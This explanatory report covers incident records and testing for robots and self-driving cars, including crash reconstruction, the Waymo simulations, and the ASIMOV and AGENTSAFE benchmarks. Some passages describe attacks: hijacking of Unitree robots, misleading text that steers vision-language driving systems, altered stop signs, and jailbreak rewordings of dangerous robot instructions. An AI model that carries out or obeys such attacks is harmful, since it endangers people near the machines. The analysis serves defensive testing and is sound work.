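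*The Agent Incident Registry*, published by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, catalogues incidents involving AI systems that take actions, including ones that drive vehicles. To compile it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate events and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records.

The registry's most useful contribution is to record how an event became public separately from whether anyone suffered real consequences. Many databases would count the takeover of a robot simply as an incident, whether a researcher demonstrated it in a laboratory or a stranger did it in someone's home and may have caused harm.

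| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack, attempted attack or misuse | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%). Excluding vulnerability reports and demonstrations raises the share to 179 of 202 (89%), because only 5 of the 285 excluded records involved real harm.

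The five exceptions show why the two fields must be separate. In one, researchers giving a demonstration ran their code on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. A robot demonstration on a public street could similarly injure someone, and the record should then show both the research purpose and the harm.

The registry has 44 records of robots, vehicles and other physical systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of them involved real harm. The registry's searches probably found machines mainly through news about accidents. Researchers have published many attacks on robots in laboratories, as Li and colleagues' survey shows, but few of these can be among the 44. The high proportion of real harm therefore doesn't mean that robots are more dangerous than software agents.

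Enkrypt AI calls its Agent Incident Registry "verified" on the registry's website, but only in the sense that each record quotes a source. The quotation proves that someone made the claim, not that the claim is true, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how the records are collected and labelled. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

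### Four kinds of evidence

The registry's four categories also work well for linking robot and vehicle records to attack classes. The only change needed is to limit the safety failures to accidents that show a failure an attacker might be able to cause.

| Evidence | Record | Part affected | Closest attack class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that happened | Traffic cones on San Francisco robotaxis, 2023 | Perception | Adversarial input, in a broad sense |
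| Attack that happened | Hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuums, 2024 | Software and network | Takeover |
| Demonstration by researchers | Control of a Unitree humanoid | Software and network; action | Takeover; manipulated commands |
| Demonstration by researchers | Misleading text that steers driving and drone systems | Reasoning, through the camera | Adversarial input |
| Demonstration by researchers | Altered stop sign | Perception | Adversarial input |
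| Disclosed vulnerability | Remote access to the Unitree Go1, 2025 | Software and network | Takeover |
| Disclosed vulnerability | Wireless set-up flaw in five Unitree models | Software and network | Takeover |
| Disclosed vulnerability | Aethon TUG hospital robots, 2022 | Software and network | Takeover |
| Accident | Tesla that reportedly mistook the moon for a traffic light (AIID 145) | Perception | Possibly adversarial input |
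| Accident | Delivery robot that reportedly failed to detect a glass bus shelter (AIID 1567) | Perception | Possibly adversarial input |

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cones. The protesters were open about what they were doing, so the intent field in an incident record would be unusually easy to fill in.

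The cones were clearly an attack on the cars' availability, but the definition of an AI security incident also requires one of the OECD's four kinds of harm. It is hard to identify any if a car stood still on an empty street for five minutes, but there would have been a security incident if the car blocked an ambulance and a patient suffered as a result.

*Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, mentions a hacker who remotely used Ecovacs vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs. The hacker only had to gain control of the vacuums, not manipulate their perception or reasoning. If the incident were recorded just as an "attack on an AI robot", a manufacturer could improve the vision model when it should be improving access controls.

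In 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that could do more damage than a robot vacuum. According to Recorded Future, the service could let outsiders locate robots around the world, view their live cameras and, in some cases, take full control. The service is a way into the robot's software. Some people call it a "backdoor", a term also used for a hidden trigger in a trained model. The two problems need different labels because they are repaired in different ways.

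Researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of Unitree's Go2, B2, G1, R1 and H1 robots. It could let someone within radio range take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others nearby. One vulnerability record would therefore cover five models and could eventually be linked to many incidents.

Demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, indicated that voice commands and short-range wireless attacks could also take over robots and spread to others nearby. Both the demonstrations and the disclosed flaw involve wireless access to Unitree robots, but an analyst would need a technical account of the demonstrations to know whether they used the same flaw.

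A vulnerable robot can still fail for ordinary reasons. According to the OECD's May 2025 entry, badly tuned software caused the H1's thrashing, but someone might attribute it to a hacker because the H1 is on the list of vulnerable robots. The vulnerability record should not be linked to this incident unless the robot's logs contain evidence of an intrusion.

In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five vulnerabilities in Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies around hospitals. Before the flaws were repaired, an intruder could have used them to control the robots or watch through their cameras. No such attack is known, and the disclosure is not evidence that one happened.

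Recorded Future describes demonstrations in which researchers used text in the physical world to influence driving, drone-landing and tracking tasks. The systems tested rely on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. The demonstrations therefore don't support Recorded Future's general conclusion that attackers could take control of a self-driving car by hiding a message on a stop sign. A car with a different design might not respond to the message, and even a car that misreads one sign may have maps or other sensors that keep it from acting on the mistake.

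One Unitree finding does not fit any of the four kinds. Researchers reported that the G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every 300 seconds without its operator's knowledge. This could be a confidentiality problem even though nobody attacked the robot, which was working as its software directed. How serious it is depends on what the data contained. Recorded Future writes in the body of its report that the data "potentially" included audio and video, but states this as fact in a caption.

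### Why is an accident the weakest evidence?

An accident shows only that a failure happened once, usually in circumstances that nobody chose. To exploit that failure, an attacker has to create the conditions for it, and those conditions have to cause it often enough to be useful.

The Tesla that reportedly mistook the moon for a traffic light is an extreme example of a failure whose cause an attacker cannot control. A yellow lamp or a picture of the moon might have the same effect, but the incident does not show this, because the mistake may have depended on the moon's height, the haze that evening and the shape of the road.

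A glass wall is much easier to arrange, but how well it would work as an attack is still unknown. Suppose that a fleet of delivery robots has passed glass shelters 10,000 times and crashed into one of them. There are two possible explanations:

- The robots usually detect glass, and this crash also required a rare reflection. An attacker who put up a sheet of glass would almost always fail.
- The robots can't detect clean glass at all, but their routes almost never lead straight towards a shelter. An attacker who put a sheet of glass directly in their way would almost always succeed.

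The accident record would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would need to know how often the robots had encountered glass, which a news report is very unlikely to include.

The other kinds of evidence leave this question less open. In a demonstration, researchers have caused the failure deliberately, though they may have chosen favourable conditions. A good vulnerability report identifies a specific weakness and explains who could reach it. A real attack shows that someone carried it out outside a laboratory at least once.

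One reasonable objection to ranking accidents last is that they happen to complete machines in real use, while a demonstration may test only one component. For example, Li and colleagues list a 2018 method for altering road signs as an attack on an object classifier, which is software that labels images. Fooling the classifier does not show that a whole car would drive through the junction. By contrast, when a Tesla slows down for the moon, the rest of the car has already failed to correct the error.

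This makes accidents better evidence of consequences, but not of what an attacker can control. A demonstration and an accident can support each other only if the demonstration shows that people can trigger an error and the accident shows that the same error can make a vehicle behave dangerously. Mistaking the moon for a yellow light and misreading an altered stop sign, for example, both count as "misread traffic signals", but they could have different causes in different parts of the software.

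The link between an incident and an attack class can also go out of date. Uber changed its software within months of the Tempe crash, so an attack modelled on that crash might not have worked on the newer version. A record of the link should therefore include the software version, if known.

Some accidents may turn out to be attacks. Researchers writing for the OECD note that it can be unclear whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, and they want a clear way for safety staff to pass a case to security staff. If a robotaxi crashes at a junction and an investigator later finds that someone tampered with a sign there, the record should move from accidents to attacks.

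Until then, the attack class of an accident should be marked as a possibility, for example with the GMF taxonomy's "potential" label. The label could change to "known" once someone has reproduced the failure on purpose and recorded how many attempts it took.

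## How are incident records turned into tests?

Engineers can rebuild a serious crash in a driving simulator and put newer software in control of one of the cars to see whether it avoids the crash, a test they can't run on a public street. Once the simulation works, they can also change the speed, timing or weather and run it thousands of times.

### One crash, step by step

Suppose that a robotaxi operator files this invented report:

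> At dusk, the vehicle was travelling straight at 25 mph on a two-way street. A cyclist came out from behind a parked van on the right. The vehicle braked, and its front right corner struck the bicycle. The cyclist broke a wrist.

The tester first extracts the road (a two-way street), the road users (the robotaxi, the cyclist and the van), their movements (the car goes straight and the cyclist crosses from the right) and the triggering event (the cyclist's sudden appearance).

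The report omits the width of the street, the cyclist's speed and how far away the car was when the cyclist came into view. If the report includes coordinates, the tester can look up the street on a map. The tester has to estimate the rest or use default values. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system that turns crash reports into tests, sets a bicycle's speed to 3 metres per second unless the report gives one.

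Suppose that the tester guesses a distance of 11 metres and runs the simulation with a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The speed at impact follows from

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × braking × (distance − initial speed × reaction time)

At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the bicycle at about 16 mph. The tester then checks whether the simulated car also hits the bicycle with its front right corner. If it does, the simulation has reproduced the original outcome, and the tester can start changing the conditions. In each run below, the tester adjusts the cyclist's timing so that the car and bicycle would still collide if the car did nothing.

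| Car's initial speed | Distance when the cyclist appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11 m | 0.5 s | Hits the bicycle at 16 mph |
| 20 mph | 11 m | 0.5 s | Stops just in time |
| 30 mph | 11 m | 0.5 s | Hits the bicycle at 24 mph |
| 25 mph | 11 m | 1.0 s | Hits the bicycle at 25 mph, before it can brake |
| 25 mph | 15 m | 0.5 s | Stops just in time |
| 25 mph | 15 m | 1.0 s | Hits the bicycle at 19 mph |

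The first and last rows both fit the report, so reproducing the collision shows only that a reconstruction could be correct. In the first row, the car reacted quickly but the cyclist appeared very late, while in the last, a car that reacted faster would have stopped. If the tester assumes 11 metres when the true distance was 15, new software will face a harder test than the original car did.

### From police reports to language models

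Police officers describe crashes in ordinary prose, which made the first step hard to automate. *Generating effective test cases for self-driving cars from police reports* (Gambi, Huynh and Fraser, 2019) presented an early solution called AC3R. It used a fixed set of crash concepts to analyse the language of a report and turned the result into a simulation, but it had difficulty with long reports. *SoVAR* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead used a large language model to extract the details, and tested the driving system Apollo with the resulting scenarios.

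More recent studies also use language models, but they start from different records. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) uses US government records of fatal crashes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses a US collection of detailed crash investigations that includes sketches. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses NHTSA's ADS crash file, and Ji and colleagues use California's reports on self-driving cars.

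| Study | Reports at the start | Scenarios | Accuracy | System tested | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 387 | 33, expanded to 1,832 for testing | 31 of the 33 matched the reports | Autoware, an open-source driving system | 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 179 collisions |
| Salsabil and Elbaum | 100 | 52 | All 52 passed three checks | None | – |
| Safa and colleagues | 100 | 2,000 variations of each scenario | 99% of extracted details correct in 50 cases | Autoware | 13 traffic-rule violations in six example scenarios |
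| Parashar and Fan | 2,295 | 20 | 17 matched the intended road, movements and work-zone setting | A simple driving program | Collisions in four scenarios before any adjustment |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Ji and colleagues, for example, corrected the language model's mistakes by hand before building the 33 scenarios. The model had correctly identified the number and type of other road users in about 97% of cases, but their positions in only 87.8%.

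### Which crashes get lost on the way?

Many reports never become tests. Salsabil and Elbaum lost 35 of their 100 reports before simulation: 17 because their software could not handle bridges or tunnels, 10 because information was missing and 8 because the crash location was inconsistent. Another 13 reports led to simulations that did not produce a collision. The remaining 52 all involve two vehicles, so they can't test how a driving system responds to a pedestrian.

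Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 records and discarded 384 because the company had withheld the narrative as confidential. Confidentiality therefore limits which crashes outside researchers can turn into tests. Parashar and Fan then kept only crashes in which both parties were going straight, turning left or turning right, which reduced the set to 235.

Ji and colleagues removed 207 of their 387 reports by searching for rear-end collisions. Excluding these crashes makes sense when another driver just failed to stop behind a self-driving car. But the self-driving car can also contribute by braking unexpectedly, as Uber's test cars may have done. A test collection without rear-end collisions would be poorly suited to finding that problem.

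### Filling in what the report omits

Salsabil and Elbaum's system downloads the real road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. A language model then works backwards from the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events to estimate where each vehicle started. A separate program checks that the vehicles are on the road and facing the right way, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

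Safa and colleagues' system fills gaps in a report with fixed defaults. If the speed is missing, the car travels at 10 metres per second, or about 22 mph. If the other vehicle's direction is missing, the system sets it to oncoming, because this is the most dangerous arrangement. These defaults let the simulation run, but 22 mph may be far too slow for a crash that sent someone to a trauma centre.

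The language model in Parashar and Fan's study was less constrained. For one group of crashes, the narratives contained no useful information, so the model invented a plausible collision at a junction. Such a scenario can still be a good test of a driving system, but it doesn't reconstruct a real crash.

The final check also varies in strength. Salsabil and Elbaum require the simulated crash to happen within 5 metres of the reported place, the vehicles to be turning or going straight as reported, and the points of impact to match within two positions on a clock face. A vehicle reported as hit at 12 o'clock, on the front, would pass if the simulated impact was anywhere from 10 to 2 o'clock. The system also steers both vehicles towards the reported crash location, so a collision near that spot is weak evidence that it estimated their starting positions correctly.

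### What did the simulated crashes reveal?

Ji and colleagues expand each starting scenario by dividing it into blocks, such as the weather, another car and that car's manoeuvres. They create several versions of each block and add the blocks one at a time. With three blocks and two versions of each, this gives 2 + 2×2 + 2×2×2 = 14 scenarios. If Autoware drives normally until the other car is added, developers can start by checking how it responds to that car.

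The researchers found 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Of these, 1,143 were problems with smoothness, such as jerky acceleration or sharp turns, which might annoy a passenger without endangering anyone. In another 185, the car failed to set off at all. The researchers traced some of the behaviours to specific defects in Autoware's code.

Scenarios with two other road users produced 62.5% of the collisions, even though there were only about half as many of them as scenarios with one. If almost all the scenarios had one or two, those with two were roughly three times as likely to end in a collision. Ji and colleagues also report that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog, but this is harder to interpret without knowing how many of all the scenarios had such weather. If about two thirds did, the weather made little difference.

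All four initial collisions in Parashar and Fan's study happened in scenarios with work zones, where the driving program often hit the cones. In one of these scenarios, the language model had added the work zone by mistake. The researchers had sorted the 235 crash records into 20 groups of similar crashes and built one scenario from each group, which gave rare conditions a better chance of being tested. Only 9 of the records involved work zones, so a random selection of 20 would have included fewer than one on average.

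They then had the language model adjust the other 16 scenarios to bring the vehicles closer together, and one round of changes succeeded in 14 of them. However, the program that failed was a simple one supplied with the simulator, and a commercial robotaxi might have no trouble with cones.

The violations Safa and colleagues recorded are weaker evidence about Autoware than they appear in the table. In one scenario, they forced the car into a junction to recreate a crash caused by brake failure. This shows that the simulation followed the report, but it is little evidence of how Autoware would approach the same junction with working brakes.

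### Waymo and the fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's code, unlike Autoware's, is not public, so outsiders cannot test it and the company ran its own reconstruction study. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a driverless taxi service.

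Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) identified 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and simulated 72 of them. To include only situations Waymo's cars could face at the time, the study excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, roads without a suitable Waymo map and roles played by heavy vehicles.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data recorded by the vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the "initiator", the driver whose unexpected action began the sequence of events. In the other 39, it replaced the "responder", who had to react.

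When the researchers replaced the original driver with Waymo's software, they shifted the car's timing so that it would still have collided with the other road user if neither reacted. Without this shift, many crashes would have disappeared simply because the car arrived at a different time. For example, if the original driver was speeding and the software was not, the car would have reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle. They also assumed that the other road user would do nothing to avoid the crash, which made the test harder.

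| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or lost control. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid those crashes almost by design. The result shows that the software doesn't repeat these mistakes, but it could make others that no human driver in Chandler had made.

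The responder result is better evidence, because robotaxis will still meet drivers who turn across their path. The software avoided 20 of the 32 collisions without hard braking or sharp steering. In one of the four less severe crashes, it reduced the impact speed from 51 to 29 mph, lowering the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

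The simulations used one version of each crash, except for a few where the researchers varied the timing of a traffic light. They assumed average sensor performance and mostly left out surrounding traffic, although a passing lorry could have hidden the other car. In the invented cyclist crash, a difference of four metres determined whether the car stopped in time, so a single reconstruction can easily give the wrong answer.

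### Can a company test itself?

Waymo made sure that the engineers who reconstructed the crashes did not know who the work was for or how it would be used, so they could not have favoured its software, even unintentionally. But Waymo still chose which crashes to include, ran its own software in its own simulator and decided how to score the results. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test without that software. The result would be more convincing if an independent organisation had chosen the crashes and supervised the runs.

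The comparison also favours the software because the study included only human drivers who had been in fatal crashes, and left out those who faced similar dangers and braked in time. In a follow-up, Waymo compared its software with NIEON, a model of how a human responds to an emergency, in the Chandler crashes where a responding driver could have acted. NIEON begins each emergency with the same driving behaviour as Waymo's software, so the comparison measures only the emergency response, not the benefit of driving more cautiously beforehand.

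### Hospital injuries as questions for robots

Google DeepMind uses hospital injury records to write safety questions for the AI models that control robots. For example, a humanoid robot in a kitchen needs to know that a hot pan is dangerous to a toddler. Hospital records are useful here because they include many toddlers with burns, while there is no large public dataset of toddlers burned by humanoids.

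*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the company's first ASIMOV benchmark, a standard set of such tests. "Semantic safety" means understanding from the situation that an action could cause harm, as distinct from staying balanced or avoiding a wall. The researchers also generated "constitutions", written rules for robots, from examples of undesirable situations. They then amended the rules with software, which tended to make them more general. For example, "don't leave a hot pan at the edge of the cooker" might become "keep hot objects away from children".

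Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). The researchers give AI models diagnostic codes and injury reports from NEISS, a US system that collects data from hospital emergency departments. The models turn this material into scenes:

| Part | Form | What a model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0-Injury | Text | A risk of injury in a written situation |
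| ASIMOV-2.0-Injury | Video | A risk of injury in a moving scene |
| ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints | Images | An action that would break a physical limit, such as lifting more than 20 kg |

For example, a hospital report might describe a child who burned a hand on an open oven door. The report could become a test question about what a humanoid robot beside the oven should do when a child walks in. The report supplies a realistic danger and the injury it could cause, but the robot is invented.

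This approach tests a model's knowledge of danger without hurting anyone, and the researchers can update it as new injury reports arrive. But a model that answers "close the oven door" may control a robot that is too slow to close it in time. The benchmark is also unlikely to reveal problems such as the Unitree H1's thrashing, because a robot can have badly tuned balance software even if its model has excellent safety knowledge.

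Records of human injuries also omit some dangers specific to robots. People rarely break someone's fingers while shaking hands, so hospital records will contain few examples, but a robot with a faulty force sensor could easily do it.

Using AI to create the scenes adds another risk. If a video generator leaves the oven door closed, the scene no longer contains the danger described in the hospital report, and a model that detects no danger would be correct. Someone therefore needs to check the generated scenes against the original reports, as in a crash reconstruction.

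### Adding an attacker

A hospital report can show that an oven is dangerous, but not how someone might get a robot to burn a person with it. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of dangerous instructions that an attacker might give a robot. It has 45 simulated household scenes with 30 dangerous tasks each, 1,350 in total. A third of the tasks would harm people, a third would damage the surroundings and a third would damage the robot. The researchers also reword every task using six known methods for getting around a model's safety rules, adding 8,100 instructions.

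People wrote the benchmark's first tasks, and AI models added more. The benchmark can therefore show which instructions a robot's model will accept, but not which of the resulting injuries are common or severe. Hospital records can help show that. A tester could choose a burn described in an injury report, recreate the kitchen where it happened, and ask for the dangerous action as an attacker would, using one of the rewording methods from the security research.

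Liu and colleagues find that current models are highly vulnerable. They separately measure whether the model recognises the relevant objects, whether it refuses or produces a plan, and whether the simulated robot can carry out the plan. A model might produce a plan for a dangerous task, but the robot might fail to carry it out because it can't open a drawer. Counting every dangerous plan as a successful attack would therefore overstate the physical harm, although a better robot might complete the same plan.

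### Does fooling one model change what a car does?

The same problem affects attacks on cars. Li and colleagues list 29 methods for deceiving visual perception, and name a single component, such as an object detector or tracker, as the target of each. For five of the methods, they list CARLA, the simulator that Ji, Safa and their colleagues used, as a source of test data. But a test can use images from a driving simulator without having a complete car drive through the scene and react to them.

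A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an altered stop sign fools a detector in 80% of camera images. A car takes 20 images as it approaches, and its software accepts that a sign is there after seeing it correctly in three of them. If mistakes in different images are independent, the car misses the sign only when two or fewer images are correct:

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

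The attack that works on 80% of images would then work on only 21% of approaches. But consecutive images look alike, so the detector's mistakes on them are probably not independent. If the detector either recognises the sign in every image of an approach or misses it in every one, the attack works on 80% of approaches. We can't tell which case applies from the detector's score alone.

A car that misses the sign may still stop, so a tester would run the complete driving system through the same scenario with the normal sign and with the altered one, keeping everything else the same. The tester would repeat both versions at different speeds and in different light. The effect of the attack would be the difference in how often the car fails to stop between the two versions.

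Commercial traffic-sign recognition is harder to test from outside. If an altered sign makes the wrong speed limit appear on the dashboard, the attack has changed what the system recognised, but the tester still has to find out whether the car uses that limit to control its speed or only shows it to the driver. In either case, the percentage of signs misread would not measure how often the car manoeuvres dangerously.

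Crash records make such a test more realistic. A report of a side collision at a stop sign can include the junction's layout, the speed of the crossing traffic and any injuries. The tester can then estimate harm from the simulated impact speed, as Scanlon and colleagues did in Chandler. If the altered sign causes many collisions, all at walking pace, it is less dangerous than an attack that causes a few at 50 mph.

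The report can't show how someone would alter the sign or what access they would need, because nobody altered it in the original crash. That information has to come from security research, a disclosed vulnerability or a record of a real attack. If the only known method requires a copy of the car's vision model, the tester should say so.

### Do tests based on old crashes miss new failures?

Tests built from past incidents are best at finding similar failures. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) argues that reproducing accidents is therefore not enough to fully test a commercial driving system. It proposes generating dangerous scenarios from videos of ordinary traffic, which are far more plentiful than crash reports.

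The Cruise collision in San Francisco supports the objection. Testers working from records of human drivers would probably not have thought to check whether a robotaxi would misjudge a collision and pull over with a woman trapped underneath. A simulation that ended at the first impact would have missed the dragging, even if it had reproduced the crash perfectly up to that point. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may fail in ways that humans do not, and that people may behave differently around them.

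Testers can vary old scenarios to create new tests. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) offers some evidence that the choice of starting scenario matters. The researchers built scenarios from developers' descriptions and images and used them as starting points for fuzzing, in which software repeatedly changes a scenario to search for failures. This improved bug detection by 33% to 124%. Crash reports might also provide good starting points, but the experiment did not test them.

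Large changes to a scenario can turn it into a different test, so variations meant to check whether a company has repaired a fault need to preserve the original cause. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a system that identifies the cause of a simulated failure and uses a language model to generate variations that keep it, for example by changing the weather but not the conflict between two routes. The system preserved the cause 6.7 percentage points more often than the comparison method, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When the researchers also counted borderline cases, the difference was 10.6 points and less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

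Variation works best for testing new combinations of known conditions, such as a familiar junction in fog. It can't easily find a failure that depends on something the simulation leaves out. For example, changing the cyclist's speed won't show how the car behaves with a bicycle trapped underneath it unless the simulation continues after the collision.

Another reply is to hold back later incidents and use them to check the tests. For example, a company could build its tests only from crashes up to the end of 2025, then count how many crashes from 2026 resemble a scenario it already had. Even in their own data, Parashar and Fan's 20 scenarios covered only 11 of the 14 combinations of road, movement and work zone. The company should then simulate the later crashes with the software that had passed the older tests. If the software fails, the older tests missed something important.

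This check works only if the later crashes had no influence on the software or the tests. Scanlon and colleagues warn that relying on the Chandler crashes alone could lead Waymo to fit its software too closely to them. Waymo also considers crashes from outside databases for its larger collection of tests, so some of the Chandler crashes may already have influenced the design. A language model can cause a similar problem if its training data included news about the crashes the tester meant to hold back.

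Changes in reporting can also distort the comparison. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, so a set of tests might seem to cover later crashes better only because the unusual minor ones are missing. A held-back crash is an independent check only until engineers change the software to avoid it. They then need a newer crash to test whether the change also works in situations they have not seen.

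## What can incident counts say about which attacks to expect?

A company that tests its robots against attackers can't simulate every attack, so it has to decide which ones come first. Past incidents seem a natural guide. In April 2021 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 92 incidents, and Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, found some degree of malicious intent in eight of them, or 9%:

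- In three, social media users or creators manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech.
- In two, hackers fooled a biometric check and stole cryptocurrency.
- In one, someone used AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official.
- In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players.
- In one, bots that edited Wikipedia kept making competing edits.

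The last two had no attacker in the usual sense, and none of the eight involved a robot or a vehicle.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's automated tracker now marks about half of the AIID's incidents as intentional, a much higher share than before. Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

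Few of these are attacks on AI. McGregor separates accidents from security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, and from misuse, in which someone uses AI to harm others. A criminal who clones a voice to trick a bank customer is misusing AI, but the voice model works as designed. Misuse and security incidents overlap when a system has safety rules. If someone talks a robot into a task it is supposed to refuse, McGregor would count the misuse as a security incident too.

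### What share of robot and vehicle incidents is deliberate?

There appears to be no published figure for robots and vehicles alone. Filtering the MIT tracker's interactive chart by the system's purpose and by intent could give a rough figure, but someone would need to check the labels by hand.

The share of deliberate incidents in the whole database can't stand in for the share among vehicle incidents, because vehicles make up so little of the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 75 automated-vehicle incidents up to February 2025 and 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, in a database of 1,200. Vehicle incidents are about 6% of the total. If all 75 were deliberate, the overall share would be only about six percentage points higher than if none were.

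Two of the 37 incidents involving Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash, or about 5%, were vandalism. This is a small set of records from one company several years ago. Neither case counts as an attack if the term covers only attempts to deceive or take over the software.

Even a reliable figure for the share of incidents that are attacks would be a poor forecast. If a fleet has 95 accidents and 5 attacks in a year, 5% of its incidents are deliberate. If better software then cuts the accidents to 45 and the number of attacks stays the same, the share of attacks doubles to 10%.

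### Why is a count not a rate?

A count becomes a rate only when someone divides it by exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents happened. By January 2026 Tesla's Robotaxis had been in 14 reported crashes in Austin, but CBS News gave no mileage for them. Electrek estimated about 800,000 miles by extrapolating from figures that Tesla had published, which gives

800,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

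Chance alone could have produced a few more or fewer crashes over the same distance. If crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For 14 observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 7.7 to 23.5. Dividing the mileage by these figures gives a range from one crash per 105,000 miles to one per 34,000 miles.

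The interval widens quickly when there are fewer events. Two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries, a rate of one such crash per 400,000 miles. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about one per 110,000 miles to one per 3.3 million, which is too wide to rank Tesla against anyone else.

These intervals also don't account for error in the mileage. If the cars had actually driven 600,000 miles, the central estimate would be one crash per 43,000 miles.

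The result is not directly comparable with the rate at which human drivers have crashes that police record, because the two counts include different events. Tesla has to report many minor collisions that a human driver would never mention to the police, and some of its reports concern other drivers hitting a stationary Robotaxi. These reports raise Tesla's rate relative to that of human drivers, although the safety monitors in the cars may have lowered it by preventing other crashes. A fairer comparison would use crashes of the same severity, such as those in which an air bag deployed, on the same kinds of street.

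It is unclear which measure of exposure to divide attack counts by. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of the opportunity to crash, but a robot with a poorly secured wireless connection can be hijacked while it is parked. For hijacking, a better measure would be the hours the robot spends switched on and within reach of strangers. For altered road signs, the best measure might be the number of signs the vehicle passes.

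### What if a fleet has never recorded an attack?

Suppose that an invented fleet has driven 100 million miles without recording a single attack on its sensors. Under the same Poisson assumptions, if the expected number of attacks over that distance is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^−λ = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3

The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about three attacks per 100 million miles.

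This assumes that the company notices and records every attack. If it records only one in ten, the expected number of recorded attacks is 0.1 × λ, and the upper bound rises to about 30. If it records one in a hundred, the bound is about 300. Nobody knows what proportion of sensor attacks companies record. It could be low, because a company that finds a plausible fault has little reason to look for an attacker.

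The calculation works only if the next 100 million miles resemble the last, so it fails once attackers adapt. That assumption is more reasonable for tyre failures than for attacks, because people choose when, where and how to act. Incident records from before protesters began stopping San Francisco's robotaxis with traffic cones would probably have contained no such attack, but once the protests began, anyone who saw a video could copy the method.

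Attacks aren't independent. One person who finds a flaw can use it on many robots, so a fleet might go from no attacks to hundreds in a day. A successful defence can also push attackers towards a different part of the machine. A fleet may have no recorded attacks only because it was too small or obscure to interest anyone, in which case its record would become less relevant as it grew.

### Do real attackers use the methods that researchers study?

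Many academic attacks on AI use gradients, which are calculations from inside a model that show how to change its input to cause a mistake. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers conducted several studies on whether anyone outside research attacks AI this way.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Some reported real cases of evasion (changing an input so that a model gets it wrong) and poisoning (tampering with training data). But ordinary security problems, such as poor access control and theft of computing resources, were also common and worried respondents more.

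*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that threat models should take account of cost, because an attacker who can get the same result with a simple trick has no reason to use a complicated one. According to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the paper grew out of a July 2022 research seminar that opened with a talk by Grosse about a survey of practitioners.

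Some of the MITRE ATLAS case studies, which might seem to be counterexamples, are research exercises. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines these and other supposedly real-world cases, and points out that even when academics attack a live system, it can be unclear who else would want to attack it.

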